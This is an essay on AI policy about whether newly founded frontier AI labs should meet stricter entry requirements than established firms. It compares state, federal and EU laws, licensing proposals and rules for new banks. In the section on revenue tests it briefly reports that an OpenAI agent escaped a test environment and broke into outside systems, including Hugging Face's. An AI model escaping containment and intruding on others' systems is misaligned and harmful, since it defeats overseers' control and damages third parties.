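# Entry requirements for newly founded frontier AI developers: should they be stricter than those for established firms?

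## What entry requirements are and why new firms might face stricter ones

An entry requirement is a condition that a firm must meet before it may begin a regulated activity, such as taking deposits or flying passengers. Governments sometimes set stricter conditions for new firms than for established ones. In the United States, for example, a new bank must hold capital worth at least 8 percent of its assets for its first three years, according to *Applying for Deposit Insurance* (2019), a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation handbook for people founding a bank. The ordinary minimum is 4 percent under the federal regulation, as reprinted by CustomsMobile.

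Legislators have mostly set lighter requirements for new AI developers than for established ones. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, applies mainly to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A new lab with no revenue therefore has fewer duties than an established rival, even if the two train equally powerful models. Should new developers instead have to hold more capital, accept tighter limits on computing power or provide fuller proof of safety than established ones?

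### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence. Nobody can reliably measure a model's capability before the model exists, so most American laws and bills use an easier measure, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's machines perform while training the model. Training means running data through a model and adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, until the outputs improve. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days of nonstop work to reach it. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, counts later fine-tuning toward the total along with the original run. Under the law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as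 it starts a training run that it intends to carry past the threshold.

A capital requirement is the minimum amount of its owners' money that a firm must keep available to absorb losses. If a bank has lent out $100 million, with $8 million coming from shareholders and the rest from depositors, it can lose $8 million on bad loans before depositors stand to lose anything. Capital in this sense differs from the money a start-up raises in a funding round, all of which it may spend on chips and salaries.

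A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer writes it, and a regulator or outside reviewer checks it for weaknesses. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for making safety cases compulsory partly on the grounds that only a handful of companies build frontier models and that those companies can afford the cost. New firms weaken both premises because they add to the number of developers and may have less money.

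A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes two points at which an AI developer could be required to hold one. A deployment licence would be needed to release a finished model widely. A development licence would be needed earlier, and the developer might have to show that it can protect its model from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents, and assesses risks before each new training run. A government could also make a licence conditional on a capital requirement or a safety case.

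### Three different policies

Debates about "barriers to entry" in AI tend to run together three policies that have little to do with one another.

One approach is to apply the same entry test to every firm. The FDIC judges all applicants for deposit insurance on the same seven statutory factors, including financial history, capital, management and the risk to the insurance fund. According to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance Applications Procedures Manual* (2019), this applies both to proposed banks and to institutions, such as credit unions, that have operated for years without FDIC insurance. A new firm may well find the test harder to pass because it has no financial history.

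An extra entry duty is a requirement that a firm must meet because it is new, in addition to those for established firms. One example is the 8 percent capital rule. Another is the FDIC condition that a new bank follow its approved business plan for three years and give notice before any material change. Such duties usually expire because the firm eventually stops being new.

California instead places lighter duties on smaller developers. It requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the state, but only large ones must write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill whose requirements would also vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

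A person can favour one of these and oppose another. Two proposals for licensing frontier AI combine a common test with help for those who would struggle to meet it. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests government subsidies to limit the compliance costs of smaller organisations. *Certified Safe* (2024) would add closer involvement by the regulator, which a new lab would probably experience as partly assistance and partly surveillance. Neither remedy sets stricter requirements for new firms. A law could also combine an extra duty for new firms with an exemption for small ones, but most new firms are small, so the exemption would cancel much of the duty unless the legislature said which one prevails.

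### New, small and untried

The three policies are easy to confuse because new firms are typically small and have inexperienced managers, though some new AI labs do not fit this description.

Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, launched a lab named Discovery Loop with three Google colleagues in August 2026. By early December it had closed a first funding round of $1.2 billion and had a founding team of 43, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reported that the four founders had worked together for between 14 and 30 years and that the company had announced no product or launch date. The firm is new, with a tiny headcount and tiny sales, but it has a lot of money and its founders are among the most experienced people in the field.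 A regulator who sorted firms by revenue would group it with the smallest start-ups, while one who looked mainly at the quality of the managers might impose no extra requirements.

Thinking Machines Lab is another example. Former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded it in February 2025, and it raised about $2 billion within five months. It had no revenue or products at that point, and nearly two-thirds of its team had come from OpenAI, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati's AI start-up* (2025). Conversely, a software company with twenty years of profits has no record with frontier models when it starts to train its first.

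For entry rules, a firm's track record matters most. A new developer here means a firm that has not yet trained and run a frontier model under outside scrutiny, which usually describes a firm in its first three years. An established developer has trained and run several. People disagree about whether the founders' experience elsewhere should count towards the new firm's record, and the answer depends on what one thinks goes wrong in young organisations.

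### Arguments for stricter entry

Regulators learn about a firm largely by watching it operate, so they have little evidence about a new one. A new bank "has no established record", in the words of the FDIC manual, so its success depends largely on its managers, capital and business plan, and examiners concentrate on those. On this view, regulators should use extra entry requirements to make up for the missing evidence and phase them out as they gather it.

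Another argument goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who in 1965 described a "liability of newness", the tendency of new organisations to fail more often than old ones. People in a new organisation must learn roles that nobody there has held before and settle who does what, which Stinchcombe said involves "high costs in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency" (quoted in the blog post *Liability of Newness*). *New Venture Survival*, a review of the research, cites another point from the same essay, that newcomers have to rely on strangers with whom they share few norms. DeVaughn and Leary (2016), in *Learn by Doing or Learn by Failing?*, stress that a new firm also lacks ties and standing with its customers, suppliers and financiers. In AI, the worry is that a new lab will make more mistakes because its staff have not yet settled who can halt a training run or which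 warning sign to take seriously.

That inference holds only if young organisations fail through their own errors. *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness* (Singh, Tucker and House, 1986) compared internal and external causes of failure in a population of voluntary social service organisations. It found more support for an external cause, lack of legitimacy, than for poor internal coordination. A charity that closes because donors have never heard of it has not made the kind of mistake that should concern a safety regulator.

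Researchers disagree about how a firm's risk of failure changes with age. Henderson (1999), in *Firm Strategy and Age Dependence*, describes two alternatives to Stinchcombe's pattern. In a "liability of adolescence", failures peak some time after the founding, once the initial money and goodwill run out. In a "liability of obsolescence", firms grow more fragile with age as the world changes around them. If AI labs follow the adolescence pattern, three years of closer inspection could end just as failures become more common.

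Stinchcombe's account only partly fits Discovery Loop, because its founders are not strangers. But Infobae reported that the team built its own version-control system, distributed file system and job scheduler in its first days, so very experienced engineers are working with tools that are months old. The founders brought their skills from Google but had to leave its routines and internal checks behind.

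New firms may also have less to lose. A company with few assets and no reputation has less reason to avoid putting other people at risk, because a court cannot collect more than the company owns (such a firm is called judgment-proof). A lab with a billion dollars has more to lose, though this may change as it spends the money.

The last argument is that each additional frontier developer may shorten every firm's lead and tempt all of them, including established firms, to test models less before release. Stricter entry requirements would limit the number of competitors, so this argument applies even if the newcomer is careful.

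### Arguments against

Entry requirements protect established firms from competition. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that AI licensing in general would create an insurmountable barrier for many would-be entrants and entrench incumbents. If that is right about a test every firm must pass, it applies more strongly to a requirement that only new firms must meet. Incumbents would also have a strong incentive to lobby for such a requirement and present it as a safety measure.

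Another objection is that harm grows with scale, so the biggest developers should have the heaviest duties. The California legislature reasoned this way in SB 53, writing in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. The objection is strong against rules for small labs with small models, but much weaker against rules for a new lab with no sales that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The danger in that case probably depends on the scale of the model, which revenue measures poorly.

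New firms also bring competition, and sometimes better methods. Travis Hill, who chairs the FDIC, has called new entrants "critical to the long-term vitality of the banking sector" (American Banker, *FDIC introduces contingent approval for de novo applicants*). In July 2026 the House of Representatives voted 270 to 155 to let new banks build up to the federal capital requirements over three years (ABA Banking Journal, *House passes Main Street Capital Access Act*, 2026), so stricter entry rules are contested even in banking, the model case for them. In AI, the better methods might be safety methods. According to BusinessLIVE, Thinking Machines Lab has said that it wants to build safer and more reliable systems than its rivals. Such promises are easy to make, but a rule that kept out every new lab would also keep out any that meant them.

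### Two meanings of failure

Much of the evidence on new firms concerns "failure", which can mean either that a firm closes because it cannot pay its debts or that its activity injures people outside the firm. Stinchcombe's liability of newness concerns organisations that cease to exist, and Singh and colleagues define it as the higher propensity of younger organisations "to die". DeVaughn and Leary also studied survival. They followed more than 2,600 new American banks and found that those under the strictest early rules were more likely to fail once those rules lapsed. SB 53 instead addresses harm to people outside the firm, defining "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a frontier model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

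Insolvency and harm to the public can each happen without the other. A lab that runs out of money, sells its chips and lays off its staff may harm only its investors. A lab with years of cash can still have its model weights stolen and used in a cyberattack.

In banking, business failure and harm to outsiders overlap, which is one reason they are easily confused. When a bank collapses, its depositors and the fund that insures them are exposed to the loss, so a high rate of insolvency among new banks is direct evidence of harm to outsiders. An AI lab has no depositors, but its insolvency could still affect safety if a firm short of cash cut its security team or released a model early to please investors. Someone would have to show that this happens, and the share of start-ups that close within five years is not evidence of it. Accident rates by age of firm would be much better evidence, and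 aviation and trucking are better places to look for them because regulators there count crashes as well as bankruptcies.

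## How AI laws and licensing proposals treat a new developer

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act can all apply to a lab that has no products or sales. None requires more of such a lab than of an established firm, and the two American laws require much less. How much less depends on whether legislators measured a developer by its income, its spending or its models.

### State laws

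SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, classes a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short transparency report when they release a new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also follow their published risk plan, which the law calls a framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the dangers from models they use internally.

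The law's penalty clause, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, covers only large developers. A new lab that concealed an incident would break the law, but the state Attorney General could not fine it under that clause. Whistleblower protection for employees who exposed the concealment gives the duty to report incidents some force, but the duty is still weak for a firm that is short of staff and rushing to release.

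New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. This test suited new labs better than California's $500 million revenue threshold because a lab with no income could meet it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended text uses California's threshold for the main duties, so well-funded labs without sales no longer have to write a framework. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

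Illinois also has a frontier-safety statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related laws. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, and its section on state laws targets all three statutes.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act attaches its duties to models. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test the model adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the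 European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. A lab that plans a 10^26 run for the European market must therefore notify the Commission before the run ends.

No developer is exempt from these duties because of its revenue. The Act calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply. The EU defines these as firms with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A lab with 43 employees, no turnover and a billion dollars in the bank can qualify, unless a corporate investor owns so much of it that the two firms' figures are counted together. But the simplification concerns how a firm demonstrates compliance, so a small lab still has to test and secure its model.

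### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it:

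- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer has also, over the preceding 36 months and together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $50 million **and** spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has had revenues above $5 billion **and** spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

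The middle tier's revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages under $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. The sponsors' June discussion draft covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July the sponsors lowered the revenue threshold and added the spending test.

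A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it is following the framework. Both duties begin one year after enactment or 90 days after the firm first qualifies, whichever is later. A very large developer must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which judges whether the framework is good enough and reports to the government at least every six months.

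The timing favours newcomers. Suppose the bill has been law for some years, and a lab that has already spent $1 billion starts selling access to its model on 1 January, earning $10 million a month. On 1 June its revenue is exactly $50 million, still too little to qualify. It qualifies on 1 July and has until 29 September to publish a framework and hire an auditor, almost nine months after the public began using the model. Under SB 53, the same lab, with revenue of $120 million a year, would not have to publish a framework.

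One provision of the bill resembles an entry requirement. After the same grace period, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department and paid a fee. The statement names the firm's contacts and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5 percent or more. The department cannot refuse the statement on safety grounds, so this is registration rather than a licence. The requirement applies only to large developers, so a new lab can start without meeting it.

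The bill would let the department raise the tiers' compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If better methods let a lab train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, only Congress could bring that lab back under the law.

### One lab under each text

The table shows how each law or proposal would treat a lab that has raised $1.2 billion, has no revenue and is partway through a training run of 10^26 operations. The $1.2 billion matches Discovery Loop's first funding round, but the training run is hypothetical. The table assumes Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced. It also includes the framework behind a draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which would cover companies with more than $500 million in revenue *or* $1 billion in yearly research spending.

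| Text | What binds the lab | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Incident reports within 15 days; transparency report at release; whistleblower protection for staff | Risk framework; summaries of internal risks; the $1 million fines |
| RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Incident reports within 72 hours; transparency report at release | Risk framework and the other duties of large developers |
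| EU AI Act (in force, if the lab plans to offer the model in the EU) | Notice to the Commission; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No exemption for lack of revenue; simpler ways to comply for a small firm |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Incident reports within 72 hours; transparency report at release; fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders | Risk framework; yearly audit; registration; outside verification |
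| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | The duties of a covered developer, once research spending reaches $1 billion in a year | The same duties until then |

The FRONTIER Act is tougher on this lab than SB 53 in one respect, because its fines apply to every frontier developer. But the lab's transparency report would contain less than an established rival's, because the report has to include risk assessments made under the developer's framework, and the lab is not required to have a framework.

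The emergency orders would apply to the lab just as they would to OpenAI or Google. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary may skip both if the danger is too immediate to wait. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new written findings. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can bring ten years in prison.

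For a firm with one model, 45 days is a long time. It is more than a third of the 116 days that ten thousand chips would need for the whole run, and the lab would have no other product to bring in revenue meanwhile. The power is formally the same for every developer, but it would burden a newcomer more. Officials could also use it only after learning of a danger, and the bill exempts this lab from the audits and quarterly risk summaries from which they would learn of one.

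The U.S. House of Representatives text is also unclear about models still in training. It counts a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts its training run, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer halfway through its run could argue that no frontier model exists yet, so regulators have nothing to suspend and it has no incident to report if somebody steals the half-trained weights. A court might reject this argument because it would leave the power to restrict "development" with little meaning. Congress could remove the doubt by covering any model that a developer intends to train past the threshold.

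### Whom a revenue test misses

The sponsors deliberately exempted smaller firms. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that the bill focuses on the handful of companies with the most powerful models, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". He argued that it leaves smaller firms free to build technology without needless federal red tape because it ties coverage to large investments in research. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes him making a similar point about focusing oversight on the largest developers.

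This argument is fair for a ten-person company that adapts somebody else's model, but weak for a lab that trains its own frontier model with a billion dollars of investors' money. If that lab employed ten people full-time on its risk framework, at a generous $1 million each, a year's work would cost less than 1 percent of the $1.2 billion. Franklin's description of the bill is also incomplete, because coverage depends on both investment and revenue. A lab could spend the entire $1.2 billion on training and meet the spending test, but remain exempt because it had sold nothing.

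Sales are a rough measure of exposure, which is one defence of revenue tests. A model without customers cannot help a customer build a weapon. But some of the dangers these laws cover arise before release, including theft of the weights and loss of control during testing. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent using an unreleased internal prototype with no customers escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The episode supports covering models before release, but because OpenAI is among the most established AI developers, it does not show that new labs are more dangerous.

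Anthropic's "or" would close much of the gap, because it would cover a lab that spent $1 billion on research in a single year even if the lab sold nothing. But our lab could spend $600 million a year for two years and stay below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window would include that spending, so the Act would cover the lab if the revenue condition were removed. A law meant to cover every lab of this kind from the start would use the compute threshold alone, as the EU does. Anthropic is an interested party, since its proposal would bind competitors that the revenue test leaves out.

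### Licensing proposals

All of these laws let a developer begin without permission. Proposals to require permission go back to 2023. In May of that year, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to take the licence away. He added that the rules should not slow down small companies, open-source projects and researchers working at a smaller scale. Under his proposal, a new firm would need a licence only if its work crossed the capability threshold, and it would then need the same licence as OpenAI.

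*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, followed that July. It predates every law described above and is best read as an early survey of the options. Its development and deployment licences would set the same conditions for every applicant, and the only special treatment for small organisations would be financial help.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework in September 2023. Companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To keep their licences, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting of adverse incidents. This framework, too, sets the same conditions for new and established firms. In practice, an established developer could meet them more easily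 because it can show testing records and incident logs, while a new one can show only plans. The framework does not specify whether plans are enough. If a regulator decided they were not, new developers would in effect face an extra entry requirement.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, goes furthest. It proposes a compute licence for operators of large data centres, a training licence for developers of models above a compute threshold, and an application licence for anyone who wants to use an approved model in a new way that substantially extends its capabilities. A company that rents its chips would need fewer licences than one that owns its data centres, so the scheme may impose more requirements on Google than on a start-up. ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence for a generation, and it intends the licences to stop dangerous projects, whoever runs them.

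None of the four proposals sets a higher standard for new firms. All of them treat the model or the machines as the source of danger. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't settle how to judge an applicant on promises alone, a problem bank examiners face when a founder has no record.

### Release controls without a licensing law

The federal government began to influence releases in 2026 without any such statute. It imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them around the start of July after a standoff with the company. A June executive order started work on voluntary safety and security standards for new models. Lau and colleagues trace the next steps through press reports. By 1 July the White House was in advanced talks with frontier companies about the standards. In mid-July Bloomberg reported that officials were considering an independent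 regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that admits and supervises American securities brokers. By 27 July the White House had sent draft standards to the frontier companies for comment, but the public had not seen a draft by the end of the month.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the federal steps of June to August de facto licensing. The executive order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Both descriptions are partly right. A company may lawfully ignore a voluntary standard but not a licensing requirement. But a firm that had just watched the government restrict a competitor's models might not feel free to ignore the standard. "Licensing" fits the export controls, which were binding, much better than it fits the standards.

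For a new developer, the process may matter more than the label. The companies that commented on the draft standards were the existing frontier labs, so a firm founded in August would face rules that its competitors had helped to shape and that it could not read in advance. The technology executives who signed an accord with President Trump in September also came from established companies. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia as signatories. Their main promises, such as internal and external auditors, are voluntary, and a newcomer has not made them.

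### Can licensing be enforced, and is it lawful?

Critics doubt that a licence would stop anyone. A lab that failed to get one could rent chips abroad, and there is recent evidence that developers use foreign data centres to get around American controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres overseas. Better algorithms can also let a developer build a capable model while staying under the compute threshold.

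The objection is weaker for the new labs considered here, which have American founders and investors and would have to persuade their staff to emigrate. They also need thousands of advanced chips for months, and suppliers can be made to check on those chips. Nvidia, for example, has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Licensing would probably reach a well-funded American start-up but not a determined foreign one, so its value depends on how many of the dangerous projects are American. A harder problem is that better algorithms can let developers build capable models below the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering thresholds would make this worse.

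Licensing also raises a constitutional difficulty in the United States, where courts are hostile to any rule that makes people get official permission before they speak, known as a prior restraint. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was a prior restraint, though the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. A year later, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech but did not rule out government regulation of what code does when it runs.

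Neither case settles the status of a trained model, whose weights are billions of numbers that no human wrote or can read. Requiring a licence to run a large training job looks like regulating conduct, while requiring one to publish weights looks much more like regulating speech, so courts might uphold a development licence but strike down a deployment licence. The design of the procedure would also matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, act within a short fixed time and allow a prompt decision by a judge. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have fixed time limits and place the burden of proof on the regulator at the administrative hearing. But except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, which might take six weeks.

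Stricter rules for new firms would add little to these problems, because courts usually accept economic regulation that treats groups of businesses differently if the legislature had a rational reason, and the lack of a track record is one.

### Does entry regulation protect incumbents?

Critics also say that licensing would mainly benefit the companies that already hold licences. Altman's testimony was open to this criticism because he was asking Congress to license a market that his own firm led. The best-known evidence about entry rules in general comes from *The Regulation of Entry*, a 2002 article by Djankov, La Porta and colleagues in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

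"The Regulation of Entry" compares what it took to start a company legally in 85 countries in 1999. It assumes the same firm in each country, a domestically owned business in the largest city that carries out ordinary industrial or commercial activities. For each country it records the number of official procedures, the minimum number of business days and the cost as a share of income per person. Canada required 2 procedures and the Dominican Republic 21. On average, starting a company took about 10 procedures and 47 business days, and cost 47 percent of a year's income per person.

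If these rules protect the public, countries with more of them should have safer or better products. The researchers looked at water pollution, deaths from accidental poisoning, deaths from intestinal infections and the number of firms with international quality certificates. Countries with heavier regulation did not have better results on these measures, and they tended to have more corruption and larger unofficial economies. More democratic governments tended to regulate entry more lightly. The researchers concluded that entry rules mostly benefit politicians and officials.

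This is a strong reason not to assume that an extra entry requirement adds safety. But it supports the claim about incumbents less than critics of licensing might hope. The study distinguishes two ways entry rules can be abused: established firms may capture them to keep rivals out, or officials may use them to collect bribes. The link with corruption fits the second explanation best, and American AI policy has not so far required many approvals from officials.

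The study's design limits the lesson further. Its hypothetical firm was exempt from industry-specific requirements, so the study left out bank charters, airline certificates and nuclear licences, which are the requirements most similar to an AI licence. It also compared countries at a single point in time, so it cannot show that the procedures caused the corruption; bad government may produce both. Finally, it measured everyday harms such as deaths from poisoning, and a country's total would barely change if a licence prevented one disaster in a rare and dangerous industry.

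Entry to frontier AI already costs about a billion dollars, so a few million in paperwork would deter few developers who could otherwise afford to compete. Delay is a more credible barrier. A lab that spends $50 million a month would spend $150 million during a three-month wait for a licence, while its established competitors went on selling. The incumbency objection is therefore a good reason to give the regulator a deadline and to keep applicants' competitors from drafting the rules, but it is not by itself a reason to let a new lab train a frontier model without any check.

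### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Like every pending bill, it will expire when the present Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

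They may not do so together. Lau and colleagues, citing a Politico report, write that Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and that Trahan has been rewriting the bill with changes Obernolte has not accepted. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

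As introduced, the bill would stop states from requiring outside certification, registration or any other approval before a developer trains or releases a model, where the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. California, for example, could not create a licence for new labs for that purpose. Trahan's version might allow one. It is less clear whether the original bill would block a state capital requirement, because it overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports but does not mention capital.

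Senators from both parties have tried to negotiate a frontier-safety bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September they were discussing a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test their products. The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden some state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The duty could suit new firms well or badly, depending on whether "reasonable" means reasonable for a company of their size or whatever the leading labs already do. Reuters could not establish how the senators would define it.

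Those talks stopped before the month ended. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said he had no agreement with the Democrats and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. He has since said he hopes the two parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. On 4 December the Associated Press still found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

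Even an agreed bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, and the signature of a president who has said that existing powers are adequate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes gridlock until the 2028 elections as a real possibility. It also reports that Democrats are divided, with proposals ranging from federal technical standards to a bank-style charter for AI firms. If the charter copied the whole banking model, it would be the sharpest break with the laws described here, because a new American bank starts with twice the ordinary minimum capital.

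## New banks: extra capital in the United States, staged permission in Britain

American regulators set stricter requirements for new banks than for established ones. British regulators often did the same until 2013, when they began letting new banks open with less capital and unfinished systems, provided they took almost no deposits until they were ready. Banking offers more evidence than most industries on whether extra entry requirements work, because American researchers have tracked whether thousands of new banks failed, were sold or survived.

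### The American capital rule

Almost every American bank needs deposit insurance from the FDIC. To get it, a new bank must start with enough capital to keep its leverage ratio at 8 percent or higher throughout its first three years. The leverage ratio is the bank's core capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, divided by its total assets. This policy was already in force by 1997 (FDIC 1997). The FDIC can ask for more capital if a bank's plan is unusually large, complex or risky (FDIC 2014).

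The rule is expensive because it applies throughout the bank's first three years. Before opening, founders have to raise enough capital for the largest size the bank will reach in that time. If they expect $400 million of assets in year three, they need 8 percent of that, or $32 million. The bank might have only $50 million of assets on opening day, which would make its capital ratio 64 percent.

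| | Total assets | Capital | Leverage ratio | Capital an established bank of that size needs at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | $50 million | $32 million | 64% | $2 million |
| End of year one | $150 million | $32 million | 21% | $6 million |
| End of year three | $400 million | $32 million | 8% | $16 million |

The table leaves out losses, which most new banks make at first. If this bank lost $4 million before it became profitable, its founders would need $36 million at the start. The pattern is otherwise realistic. In an FDIC staff study, *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks*, Lee and Yom (2016) found that the typical new bank opened with capital equal to 48 to 77 percent of its assets, depending on the year, and that its assets roughly tripled in the following year. Most founders aim for less than $400 million in assets, though. National Law Review reported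 that the few banks approved in the years after the financial crisis proposed starting capital of $16 million to $25 million, enough to support about $200 million to $310 million of assets at 8 percent.

A new bank with a strong parent can open with less capital. Under a revision the FDIC drew up in the late 1990s, a subsidiary of a well-managed holding company needs only enough capital for its first year if the parent promises in writing to keep the subsidiary's capital ratio at 8 percent for three years.

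The rule requires a new bank to hold twice the 4 percent minimum for established banks, but the gap is often smaller in practice. Small established banks may choose a simpler regime, in which they meet a single leverage ratio and skip more complicated calculations. Regulators proposed in December 2025 to cut that ratio from 9 percent to 8, and FDIC staff have since sent the agency's board a memorandum with a final rule at 8 percent. A small bank that chooses this regime holds at least as much capital as a new one. The heavier burden on a new bank is that, before it opens, it must raise the capital it will need in its third year.

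Regulators also watch new banks more closely. *Considering Bank Age and Performance for De Novo Status*, a 2022 Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City article by Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, sets out the timetable. Examiners make a targeted visit within six months of opening and a full examination within twelve. They then return every twelve months until the bank has had three full examinations and has operated for at least three years. Examiners usually visit a healthy community bank every 18 months. Regulators also limit the dividends a new bank may pay, which stops its owners from taking the capital out. The bank must follow its approved business plan for the same three years. The October 2025 edition of the FDIC handbook for founders keeps the requirements for yearly audits, insurance against fraud by staff, and three years of extra capital.

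Jones and colleagues give several reasons for this caution. Some borrowers go to a new bank because older banks have turned them down. A new bank's managers are still working out how much risk to accept. Experienced managers may have built their careers at established banks, and that experience may not carry over to running a new one. The last point is relevant to AI labs whose founders come from Google or OpenAI. American bank regulators require experienced managers and still impose the extra duties.

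### What the owners stand to lose

Capital can make a bank safer by absorbing losses and by giving its owners an incentive to be careful. The economist Michael Keeley made the best-known version of the incentive argument in the *American Economic Review* in 1990. A bank's charter, its licence to operate, is valuable to its owners because it lets them earn future profits. If the bank fails, they lose those profits along with their capital, so owners with more future profit to lose will take less risk.

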